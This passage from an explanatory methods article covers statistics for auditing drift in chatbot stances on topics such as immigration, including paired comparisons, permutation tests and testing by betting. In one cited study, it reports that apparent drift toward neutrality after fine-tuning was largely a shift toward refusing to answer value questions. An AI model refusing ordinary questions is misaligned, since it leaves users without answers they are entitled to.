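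Repeated rounds also give a baseline for measuring later change, but only if they include the ordinary variation that will also be present in June. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for thirty days. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action on average. The two scores had opposite signs in under 1% of cases for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini.

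Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this mostly to the order of the actions, which stayed the same within a day and changed overnight. Over the next 24 days the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral, whose system changed in the middle of the month. An auditor who used the same-day runs as her baseline and then shuffled the questions in June could have mistaken the shuffle for drift. She should keep the order fixed or vary it in both rounds.

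### When related questions deserve different answers

Measuring consistency across a topic can penalise sensible distinctions, such as the one between the morality and the legality of euthanasia. Moore and colleagues therefore expect less consistency across a topic than across paraphrases, but their score can't separate a considered distinction from a contradiction.

A model's answers may differ most between questions of principle and questions about particular laws. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss political questionnaire with their votes on 48 actual referenda. Across nine models, the correlation between the two was −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referenda, about as often on progressive proposals as on conservative ones. A mismatch between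 principles and votes needn't be incoherent, since someone can support a principle and reject a badly drafted bill. But an auditor who includes both kinds of question in one family should report their results separately.

One reply to the objection is to test only pairs whose logical relation people agree on. As Oesterheld points out, we are often confident about how two answers should relate even when we disagree about which answers are right. Three relations cover most of what an auditor needs:

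- Two paraphrases should receive the same answer.
- A statement and its negation should receive opposite answers.
- If one position implies another, support for the first shouldn't exceed support for the second.

Anyone who wants the country to take twice as many refugees also wants it to take more, so the first view implies the second. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) expresses such an implication as a probability. It treats the model's possible combinations of answers as "worlds", adds up the probabilities of those in which the first statement is true and the second false, and subtracts the total from one. An auditor who asks the two questions in separate conversations can't observe the combinations, but she can calculate an upper limit for the result. If 60% of answers favour doubling the intake and only 50% favour increasing it, the contradictory combinations have a total probability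 of at least 10%, so the implication holds with a probability of at most 90%.

Question pairs need to be chosen carefully. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* reversed each of its questions to see whether models just agreed with the wording, and recorded a changed stance in 27 of 216 combinations of model and issue. Asking whether Russia was justified in invading Ukraine and then whether it was unjustified is a fair test. Asking whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land and then whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs is not, because a person could answer yes to both without contradiction.

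In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) extended logical checks to written answers. They asked three small or medium-sized open models about moral dilemmas from the standpoint of one ethical theory at a time, with three versions of each scenario. Google's Gemini and human annotators translated the answers into formal statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and the researchers checked each pair of answers for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and scenario. However, the versions of a scenario raised slightly different moral tensions, so some conflicting answers may have been reasonable responses to different questions. Translating answers into logic can also turn a qualified remark into a strict rule.

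For the immigration audit, a handful of agreed pairs is enough. They can't replace the broader family, because most of a stance on immigration doesn't follow logically from any single answer. They also can't detect drift on their own, since a model that moves from always supporting both refugee proposals to always opposing both satisfies the implication on each date. They are useful when a question's score moves unexpectedly. If support for taking more refugees rises under one wording and falls under an equivalent one, the auditor should examine the wording before reporting a change of stance.

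## Estimating a shift shared by the questions on a topic

A model's stance can reverse while its consistency score stays the same, so an auditor needs a separate measure of how far the stance has moved. She can easily calculate a basic one by averaging the stance over the family on each date and subtracting. It is harder to find out how much of the difference the questions share, and whether it would extend to questions she didn't ask.

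### Topic stance, drift magnitude and drift time

Suppose a family has *n* questions and the model answers each one *K* times. For answer *j* to question *i*, the judge gives a probability *p*ᵢⱼ(*s*) that the answer takes stance *s*. Bhatia and colleagues define the model's stance on the topic as the average of these probabilities over both questions and answers:

*v*(*s*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (1/*K*) Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ(*s*).

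If the judge gives only a label, *p* is 1 for the labeled stance and 0 for the others, and *v* is the share of answers with that label. Averaging each question's answers first makes every question count equally, even if a few answers to one of them are lost.

The drift magnitude for a stance is the later value minus the earlier one:

*M*(*s*) = *v*_June(*s*) − *v*_March(*s*).

The probabilities of support, neutral and oppose add up to one on each date, so their three drift magnitudes add up to zero. If the probability of neutral rises by 0.38, the probabilities of support and oppose together fall by 0.38. An auditor should report all three magnitudes, because the neutral figure alone doesn't show which of the other two fell more.

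Drift time measures how early in training a change happened, using checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Bhatia and colleagues find the highest or lowest probability that a stance reaches during a training stage, then find the first checkpoint where the probability is within the 95% confidence interval of that extreme. Drift time is the number of steps to that checkpoint divided by the total number of steps. A value of 0.09 means the probability had nearly reached that extreme after 9% of the training.

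Drift time can't be measured more finely than the gaps between checkpoints, and it means little when the stance hasn't moved. In one of the study's runs, opposition to abortion had a drift magnitude of 0.00 but a drift time of 0.14, which marks only the point where random variation came close to its peak. Outside auditors can't calculate drift time because they see only the versions a provider releases.

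### What "Value Drifts" found

Bhatia and colleagues started from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote to chatbots about their values. They had GPT-4o turn the prompts into questions, sorted these automatically into 22 categories, and kept 11 on which people's values clearly differ, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The test set had 50 questions from each of the 11, 550 in all. Each checkpoint answered every question five times, giving 2,750 answers. Some categories make poor stance targets. For example, nobody can simply support or oppose "elections and politics".

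The models were Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). The first training stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples came from either WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers written by a model.

Training on Alpaca left the smaller Llama's neutral answers on immigration almost unchanged (a rise of 0.01). After training on WildChat they rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved their first checkpoint at about that point, so the change may have happened even sooner.

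This probably happened because the models copied the stances in their training data. When the researchers scored the relevant examples in each dataset, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined more closely, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Much of the apparent move toward neutrality may therefore have been a move toward refusing to answer.

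The second stage was preference training, which teaches the model to favour whichever of two answers to the same prompt was marked as better. The researchers compared three methods. PPO trains a separate model to score answers and penalises the main model for diverging from its starting version. DPO trains the main model directly on the pairs but still compares it with the starting version. SIMPO drops that comparison and stops widening the gap between the two answers once the better one is ahead by a set margin.

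With one of the two standard preference datasets, SIMPO raised support for immigration by 0.18 and for climate action by 0.27. Both rises are larger than the 0.15 rise that the researchers treat as a real effect of Alpaca, so they go too far in describing the drift with the two datasets as minimal or absent. Most of the other changes were smaller, plausibly because the two answers in a standard pair usually differ in style or length and rarely in stance.

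To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained one set of models to prefer the supportive answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows the results for the smaller Llama after WildChat training.

| Topic and method | Rise in support when trained toward support | Rise in opposition when trained toward opposition |
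|---|---|---|
| Immigration, PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Immigration, DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Immigration, SIMPO | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Abortion, PPO | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Abortion, DPO | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Abortion, SIMPO | 0.43 | 0.00 |

So preference training can move a stance a long way if the paired answers disagree about the topic. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans toward but only partly produces one it doesn't. The immigration figures fit that account better than the abortion figures do, since on abortion the model moved almost entirely to whichever side the training favoured.

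Their conclusion that PPO preserves the earlier stance is also less certain than it looks. For a model first trained on Alpaca, they report that PPO toward opposition cut support for immigration by 0.35. However, they report identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, so at least one set must be wrong.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found a similar difference between the two stages. They trained 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers that mixed majority Democratic and majority Republican opinions in different proportions. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy back to the middle, while DPO on a balanced mixture kept them close to where the first round had left them.

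Bhatia and colleagues draw confidence bands around their stance curves but give no standard errors for the drift magnitudes. The tables don't show whether a drift of 0.11 reflects a shift across fifty questions, a large jump on a few of them, or partly chance.

### Pairing each question with itself

The gains in the eight-question immigration family from the earlier audit are too uniform to show how to answer this. Every question gained between one and three supportive answers out of twenty, whereas sampling alone would normally scatter the gains by about three answers in either direction. The table below gives a more realistic version, with one set of March results, two possible sets of June results, and 100 answers per question on each date. Each figure is the percentage of answers coded as supporting easier immigration.

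| Question | March | Broad shift, June | Change | Concentrated shift, June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take more refugees | 55 | 77 | +22 | 64 | +9 |
| Keep asylum intake to a minimum | 45 | 49 | +4 | 39 | −6 |
| Let employers recruit abroad more freely | 50 | 64 | +14 | 54 | +4 |
| Make employers advertise locally first | 25 | 34 | +9 | 95 | +70 |
| Offer undocumented residents citizenship | 60 | 57 | −3 | 52 | −8 |
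| Make staff report undocumented migrants | 60 | 79 | +19 | 67 | +7 |
| Make permanent permits the norm | 45 | 53 | +8 | 40 | −5 |
| Deport for minor offences | 60 | 67 | +7 | 69 | +9 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | +10 | 60 | +10 |

The drift magnitude for support is 0.10 in both cases. In the first, answers to seven of the eight questions moved toward support. In the second, one question accounts for nearly all of the rise, and support on the other seven rose by an average of 1.4 points.

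The auditor first subtracts each question's March figure from its June figure. Averaging these changes gives the same ten points as subtracting the two overall averages, but with much less uncertainty. The question about local advertising, for example, scores far below the others in March. If the auditor treated March and June as two unrelated sets of questions, she would have to allow for the chance that one set happened to contain more questions like that. Pairing each question with itself removes this source of uncertainty. In the broad case, it reduces the standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate, from 6.8 points to 2.9.

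In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends paired comparison for any two models that answer the same questions and calls the gain in precision free. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimates the gain for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. Without pairing, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. HumanEval problems have right and wrong answers, so the gain for stances may differ. It depends on how consistently the questions that scored high in March also score high in June.

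### Separating the shared shift from the rest

Each question's change *d*ᵢ can be written as a sum:

*d*ᵢ = Δ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

Δ is the shift the questions share, which the auditor wants to estimate. *u*ᵢ is the model's true shift on question *i* minus Δ. *e*ᵢ is the error from having a limited number of answers, plus any error by the judge. The average of the changes estimates Δ because *u*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ tend to cancel across questions.

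There is good reason to expect *u*ᵢ to differ from zero. Liu and colleagues trained their models on reworded versions of some survey questions, then tested them on those questions and others. The models' opinions shifted in the same direction on both sets, but less on the questions that the training hadn't covered. Likewise, if a provider updates a chatbot with training data that discusses refugees, its answers about refugees could shift, and its answers about work permits could shift the same way but only weakly.

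The auditor can estimate how much the true changes vary. In the broad case, the eight observed changes have a variance of 65.7 (in squared percentage points). From the number of answers and the shares in the table, she can calculate that sampling alone would produce a variance of about 45.8. The remaining 19.9 is the estimated variance of *u*ᵢ, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. So her best guess is that the model moved by about ten points on a typical question, and that the true changes on individual questions vary around this by four or five points.

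That last figure is very rough because it is based on only eight questions. Even if the model had moved by exactly ten points on every question, sampling alone would produce a spread this large nearly one time in five.

### Treating questions as the independent units

The standard error of the average change follows from the spread of the changes:

SE = √[ Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ],

where *d̄* is the average change. In the broad case, the squared differences from ten add up to 460. Dividing by 8 × 7 gives 8.2, and the square root is 2.9 points. In the concentrated case, they add up to 4,452, and the standard error is 8.9 points.

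An auditor who instead treated all 1,600 answers as independent would get a standard error of 2.5 points in both cases, because that calculation uses only the totals, 400 supportive answers in March and 480 in June. She would report a difference four times its standard error, without knowing that one question caused the second result.

The two calculations measure different things. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's performance on the particular questions in a test from its performance on the wider set of questions like them. The figure of 2.5 points is roughly right for the first, and is the one to use if only these eight questions matter, for example because they are the ones in a government's voter guide. An auditor who wants to draw a conclusion about immigration as a whole needs the second.

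Asking the same questions more often can't make up for having few of them. With 10,000 answers to each question, the standard error calculated across answers would fall to a quarter of a point. The standard error calculated across questions would never fall below about 1.6 points in the broad case and would stay above 8 in the concentrated case, because the real differences between questions would remain.

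The same problem arises within each question if the auditor asks it in several wordings. Five wordings of eight questions give forty rows of data, but these aren't forty independent pieces of evidence if the wordings of a question move together. Miller handles this with clustered standard errors. For each cluster, here a question with all its wordings, the auditor adds up how far the changes lie above or below the overall average. She squares these sums, adds them, takes the square root, and divides by the total number of rows. Each question then counts as one piece of evidence if its wordings all move alike, while each row counts separately if they move independently.

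The correction can be large. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was three times as large. On MGSM, which has translations of the same maths problems, it was nearly twice as large, so counting the Spanish version of a question as a new question would understate the error. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

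When every question has the same number of wordings, it's simpler to average the wordings first and apply the formula above to the eight questions. The result is almost the same as with Miller's version, which gives 2.7 instead of 2.9 in the broad case because it lacks the small correction for estimating the average from the same data.

Different questions can also overlap. If three of the eight were about refugee numbers, a change in the model's view on that subject would count three times. The auditor could treat each area as a cluster, but with only four areas the estimate would be nearly useless. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, automatically group test prompts with similar meanings and account for the groups in the analysis. For a small family, reading the questions carefully for overlap before the baseline works better.

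### Intervals from a small family

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, but that multiplier assumes a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such intervals are usually far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The standard correction is to use Student's *t* distribution, which raises the multiplier to 2.36 for eight changes. The interval is then 3 to 17 points for the broad case and −11 to 31 points for the concentrated case.

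Even this assumes that the changes roughly follow a bell curve, which eight numbers can't confirm and which the jump of 70 points clearly doesn't fit. The software package from Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. By that standard, the eight-question example is useful only for showing the arithmetic.

A popular alternative is the bootstrap. The auditor draws questions at random from her own family, with repeats allowed, and calculates their average. She does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains 95% of the averages. Kaplan draws whole questions, which keeps the six wordings of each together. In Arawjo's simulations, nearly all bootstrap methods gave intervals that were too narrow with fewer than 100 items. Kaplan had only thirty questions on self-interest, yet his forty comparisons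 of a model with itself gave no more false alarms than a correct method would. Forty comparisons are too few to rule out a somewhat higher error rate, but they are a better guide to that test than a general simulation. An auditor can likewise compare a model with itself on her own questions before she relies on any of these intervals.

### The sign test

The sign test ignores the size of the changes, so it doesn't assume they follow a particular distribution. If the model hasn't changed, each question's score is as likely to move up as down. The auditor leaves out any question whose score is the same on both dates, counts how many of the rest moved each way, and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven.

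In the broad case, seven questions rose and one fell. Eight coin tosses can come out in 256 ways, of which nine have at least seven heads and nine have at least seven tails, so the p-value is 18/256, or 0.07. In the concentrated case, the split is five to three, and the p-value is 0.73.

One extreme question has little effect on the test, since a rise of 70 points counts the same as a rise of one. But ignoring size discards a lot of information. With eight questions, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if all eight move the same way. Arawjo therefore treats the test as the conservative choice and normally uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and compares the ranks of the rises with those of the falls. The Wilcoxon p-value is 0.016 in the broad case, where the only fall is also the smallest change, and about 0.31 in the concentrated case.

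The sign test also treats overlapping questions as independent, so it needs one result per question, not one per wording. It depends on balanced coding too, because without it a model that had only become more agreeable could produce the same seven-to-one split.

### A simple hierarchical model

A hierarchical model estimates the shared shift and the question-level changes together. *t* is 0 in March and 1 in June, and *p*ᵢₜ is the probability that the model's answer to question *i* is supportive at that date:

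logit(*p*ᵢₜ) = *a*ᵢ + (Δ + *u*ᵢ)*t*.

Here *a*ᵢ is the question's starting point, and Δ and *u*ᵢ have the same roles as before. In the model, the *u*ᵢ follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a width estimated from the data. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], and using it keeps predicted support below 100%. A shift that takes a question from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5. The same shift takes a question at 90% to about 93%, rather than 100%.

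The main benefit of a hierarchical model is partial pooling. The auditor could estimate each question's change separately, which would give her eight noisy numbers, or she could assume that all the questions changed by the same amount. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that a hierarchical model is a compromise between these approaches and gives more stable estimates, particularly when some questions have more answers than others.

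This example uses a simplified version of the model, in percentage points. In the broad case, real differences between questions make up 19.9 of the total variance of 65.7, or about 30%, so the model keeps 30% of each question's distance from the average. The refugee question rose by 22 points, but its estimated rise is about 14. The citizenship question appeared to fall by 3 points, but its estimate is a rise of about 6, because most of its shortfall from the average is probably sampling noise.

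Something similar happened in Kaplan's study. His preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and self-interest stood out, with a drop of about 18 points in acceptable answers. When he tested again with new questions on self-interest, the drop was 12 points. The size of the most extreme result in a group is usually partly due to luck.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, free software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models, and recommend the models especially when each evaluation has fewer than twenty data points. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that its models, which are included in the same package, gave estimates of how reasoning effort affects results that were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as bootstrap estimates. NIST got narrower intervals from this approach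 than from simple averages, but notes that it depends on more assumptions.

Those assumptions matter in the concentrated case, where one question changed by 70 points and the other seven hardly moved. A bell curve wide enough to include the 70-point change has a width of about 24 points, so the model would imply that changes typically differ by that much across immigration questions. With so few questions, the result also depends on what the auditor assumes before fitting the model. For a single topic with equal numbers of answers, the paired average and its standard error are usually enough. The hierarchical model is worth the extra work when she has several topics or missing answers, or wants to know which questions moved most.

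### Reporting the average and the direction

The auditor should report both the average shift and the number of questions that moved. The average alone is not enough because it is the same in the two cases, and the count alone would be the same whether a question shifted by two points or by twenty. It also helps to report the average without the question that moved most.

| | Broad shift | Concentrated shift |
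|---|---|---|
| Average change | +10 points | +10 points |
| 95% interval, questions as units | 3 to 17 | −11 to 31 |
| Questions that rose | 7 of 8 (88%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Questions that fell | 1 of 8 (13%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Average without the largest change | +8.3 points | +1.4 points |

The model changed, even though the interval in the second column is wide. Support on the advertising question rose from 25% to 95%, too large a rise to be due to chance with 100 answers on each date. The wide interval means only that we can infer little from this result about other questions on immigration.

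The share of questions that appear to rise depends on how many answers each question gets. Suppose true support rises from 50% to 60% on every question. With 100 answers per question, about 92% of the questions will appear to rise. With 20, only about 68% will, while 21% will appear to fall and the rest will show no change. A shift shared by every question can therefore show up as a rise in only about two-thirds of them, so the auditor should compare the share she observes with the share she would expect for her number of answers.

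Some studies average the sizes of the changes and ignore their direction. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) does this across several kinds of safety-related behaviour and finds that supervised fine-tuning changes models more, and more unevenly, than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This method suits measuring how much a model has changed overall, but it would mislead as a measure of a shared shift, because noise doesn't cancel out when direction is ignored. In the eight-question audit, a model that hadn't changed at all would show an average absolute change of between five and six points.

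Averaging too widely has the opposite fault. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across all seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, even though the score for self-interest had clearly shifted. Similarly, an average over immigration, abortion and the death penalty could hide a drift on immigration.

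## Testing whether the answers have changed

The average shift and its standard error show how far a stance seems to have moved, but the interval around the average assumes that the changes roughly follow a bell curve. A permutation test doesn't need that assumption. The auditor mixes the March and June answers, splits them at random into two piles, and repeats this many times to see how often random piles differ as much as the real ones. However, she has to fix the number of answers in advance. If she wants to check the results as they arrive and stop once she has seen enough, she needs a test that stays valid however often she looks.

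### Comparing the text of the answers

In *Has My System Prompt Been Used?*, Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues (2025) devised a permutation test for companies that suspect someone of running a chatbot on their stolen system prompt. Kröger and Barkett adapted it to compare one chatbot with itself on two dates. It works as follows:

1. The auditor asks each question *k* times on each date.
2. A small language model turns every answer into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists.
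3. She averages all the March embeddings into one list and all the June embeddings into another, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages.
4. For each question, she pools the March and June answers, shuffles them, and deals them back into two groups of *k*. She then recalculates the averages and their similarity.
5. She repeats step 4 *N* times and counts the shuffles, *c*, in which the similarity is as low as the real one or lower.

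The cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where ‖*a*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and the averages were (0.8, 0.6) in March and (0.6, 0.8) in June. Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

If the model hasn't changed, the dates on the answers to a question are interchangeable, and the real similarity should look like a typical shuffled one. The p-value is *c*/*N*, the share of shuffles with a similarity at least as low as the real one. If the real similarity is 0.96 and 12 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.96 or less, the p-value is 0.012. The auditor shuffles within each question because answers about refugees and answers about work permits have very different embeddings. If the auditor shuffled all the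 answers together, some piles would contain more answers about refugees than others, and the resulting differences between piles could hide a real change.

When no shuffle is as extreme as the real result, *c*/*N* is zero, which would mean that chance could never have produced it. The usual correction counts the real arrangement as one of the shuffles:

*p* = (*c* + 1) / (*N* + 1).

With the correction, the smallest possible p-value from 1,000 shuffles is about 0.001. Kröger and Barkett use the uncorrected formula and report an average p-value of 0.000 for the changes they detected. At their threshold of 0.05, the correction would rarely change whether a result counts as significant.

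### Detecting a changed system prompt

Kröger and Barkett tested the method by comparing answers given under a neutral system prompt with answers given under a biased one. The control comparisons used the same prompt for both sets of answers.

| Change to the system prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.95 |
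| Religious belief | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.95 |
| Religious belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.98 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 1.00 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 0.99 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 0.98 |
| Conservative Christian worldview | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 1.00 |

The religious prompts covered twenty outlooks, from Catholic to atheist. The conspiracy prompts told the model to sympathise with a story, such as the faked Moon landing, without mentioning it. The questions were about general political matters, such as what government should do about economic inequality, and never mentioned these stories, so the test detected the added instruction from its side effects.

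False alarms occurred in 5 of the 196 control comparisons (2.6%), which is consistent with the 5% that the threshold allows. The detection rates are harder to interpret. Each experiment used only five questions, and Kröger and Barkett don't say how many answers they collected to each, so it is unclear how much data the test needs to be this accurate. The Grok result comes from repeatedly testing a single altered version of xAI's published prompt, so it shows that the test reliably detects that alteration, but not that it would detect others. All the changes were to system prompts, and fine-tuning might change the answers in different ways.

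A larger problem is that none of the controls contained a harmless addition. The biased prompts were longer than their neutral partners and often gave the model a character to play. Some of the conspiracy prompts also asked for a delicate or refined tone. That may be why the test missed only one of 186 conspiracy prompts but nine of 231 religious ones, although the researchers had expected the conspiracy prompts to be harder to detect. The experiments can't show how much of the detected difference was in the models' opinions and how much in their manner.

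### A difference without a direction

Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference. In a later study of similar tests, *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) recognised copied system prompts from embeddings, usually with as few as 25 questions and three answers to each. But adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone could defeat the method, because the answers no longer looked alike even though the copied instructions were still there. On a task with short answers, the method's score fell from 0.978 to 0.547, where 0.5 is chance.

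When the opinions in the answers have changed, cosine similarity can't show in which direction. In the two-number example, suppose the first number rises with support for immigration and the second with opposition. The move from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8) is toward opposition, while a move to about (0.94, 0.35) would be toward support, but the similarity to March is 0.96 in both cases. The direction is even harder to identify in real embeddings, because no single entry has such a clear meaning.

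The test also averages the embeddings over all questions before comparing dates, so opposite changes on two questions can cancel out. Newer methods avoid this by measuring a distance for each question and adding up the distances. They still don't give the direction of the change, since a distance is never negative.

### Shuffling stance scores

The auditor can solve most of these problems by keeping the shuffle and replacing the embeddings with stance scores. Her test statistic is then the average June score minus the average March score, so a positive result means more support for immigration in June. She counts the shuffles that produce a difference at least as far from zero as the observed one. A typing error or a more formal tone now affects the result only if it changes the stance that the judge assigns.

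An experiment on tool selection suggests that comparing models' choices instead of their wording reduces false alarms. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a way to check whether a provider is really running the model it advertises. They offered models several equivalent tools, such as three calendar services, recorded which one each model picked, and shuffled those choices within each question. They then added harmless system prompts to five small models: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service instruction. In 15 comparisons, the test on tool choices wrongly reported a different model once, compared with ten times for a test that compared the text character by character and three times for one that used embeddings. The numbers are small, and choosing a calendar service is different from taking a political position, but it makes sense that a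 test that ignores wording would raise fewer false alarms when a harmless prompt changes the wording.

Shuffling answers within questions shows only whether the answers to these particular questions have changed. For the ten-point rise in the eight-question family with 100 answers per question, the chance of a shuffled difference that large is below one in 20,000, whether the rise is broad or concentrated in one question. With 1,000 shuffles, the corrected p-value would almost certainly be 0.001 in both cases.

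To test for a shift shared across the topic, the auditor can swap the dates of whole questions instead of single answers. Swapping March and June for a question reverses the sign of its change. If the model has no overall tendency to move either way, all 256 combinations of signs are equally likely, as in the sign test, but this test also uses the size of each change. In the broad case, the changes are +22, +4, +14, +9, −3, +19, +8 and +7, which average +10 points. The only other combination that averages at least +10 is the one where the −3 also becomes positive. Reversing every sign in these two combinations gives two more with averages of −10 or lower, so the p-value is 4/256.

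| | Shuffling answers within questions | Swapping whole questions |
|---|---|---|
| Broad shift | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Concentrated shift | 0.001 | 0.32 |

The auditor should run both versions. Together they show that the model changed in both cases, but that only the broad case is good evidence of a coordinated shift.

A test that swaps whole questions needs more than a handful of them. With five, as in each of Kröger and Barkett's experiments, there are 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, and no result could pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Törnberg and Schimmel were close to this limit when they used a sign-flip test to check whether models accommodate conservatives more than progressives. They had one figure for each of six models, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.03.

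Both versions compare only averages. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) used a paired permutation test to compare people's stances with simulated ones, and notes that such a test detects directional shifts well but doesn't compare variances. Suppose the chatbot gave only balanced answers in March, but in June argued for immigration half the time and against it half the time. If answers for immigration score +1, balanced answers 0 and answers against it −1, the average is zero in both months. The auditor can detect this change by running the test again on the share of balanced answers.

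The choice of statistic also affects how an auditor should divide her queries between more questions and more answers per question. Wang and colleagues added up squared differences over their questions. They told different models apart 69% of the time with 60 questions and five answers to each, and 95% of the time with 30 questions and ten answers to each, for the same total number of answers. Squared differences are never negative, so the noise from each extra question accumulates. In a signed average, noise tends to cancel, so spreading the same number of answers over more questions barely weakens the test. An auditor who uses signed stance scores can therefore use the broad family of questions she needs to draw a conclusion about the topic.

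### Testing by betting

A permutation test keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if the auditor runs it once. If she tests after every new batch of answers and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the overall rate rises. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* by using a method called testing by betting.

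The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis that the model is unchanged. The odds are fair, so if the model really is unchanged, her expected wealth never rises above 1. If she gets rich anyway, the null hypothesis becomes hard to believe. After each batch of answers, she multiplies her wealth by a betting score, which is above 1 if the bet paid off and below 1 if it didn't:

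*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × *S*ₜ.

She raises the alarm when her wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate she accepts. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 20. Suppose the model has changed and her wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 with each batch.

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 25.6 |

She raises the alarm after the eighth batch. Real wealth grows less smoothly, and an unlucky batch can reduce it.

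Ville's inequality implies that, if the model is unchanged, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many batches she collects. This is because an auditor could stop betting once she reached 20. If more than one in twenty auditors of unchanged models did so, the average wealth of all such auditors would exceed 1, which fair odds rule out. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid because the auditor may look after every batch, stop early, or continue longer than planned.

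Richter and colleagues construct the bet as follows. Both versions of the model answer the same prompts, and a scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. Let *b*ᵢ be the old version's score on prompt *i* and *b*ᵢ′ the new version's. A small neural network, φ, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. The betting score for a batch is

*S*ₜ = Πᵢ [1 + φ(*b*ᵢ) − φ(*b*ᵢ′)] / *e*^ε.

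The auditor trains the network on all the earlier batches to make this product as large as possible, so it learns how the two versions' scores differ. The auditor must not train it on the current batch before testing it on that batch, because the network would then be tested on scores it had already been fitted to.

The tolerance ε is the amount of change the auditor is willing to ignore. At ε = 0, any change counts. If the versions are the same, the two φ terms cancel on average, so each factor has an expected value of 1 and the bet is fair. When ε is positive, the null hypothesis is that the versions differ by at most ε, measured as the largest average gap between φ(*b*) and φ(*b*′) that any permitted network could find. The expected value of the numerator is then at most 1 + ε. Since *e*^ε is at least 1 + ε, dividing by it keeps each factor's expected value at or below 1, so the bet is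 not favourable.

### Results on toxicity and translation

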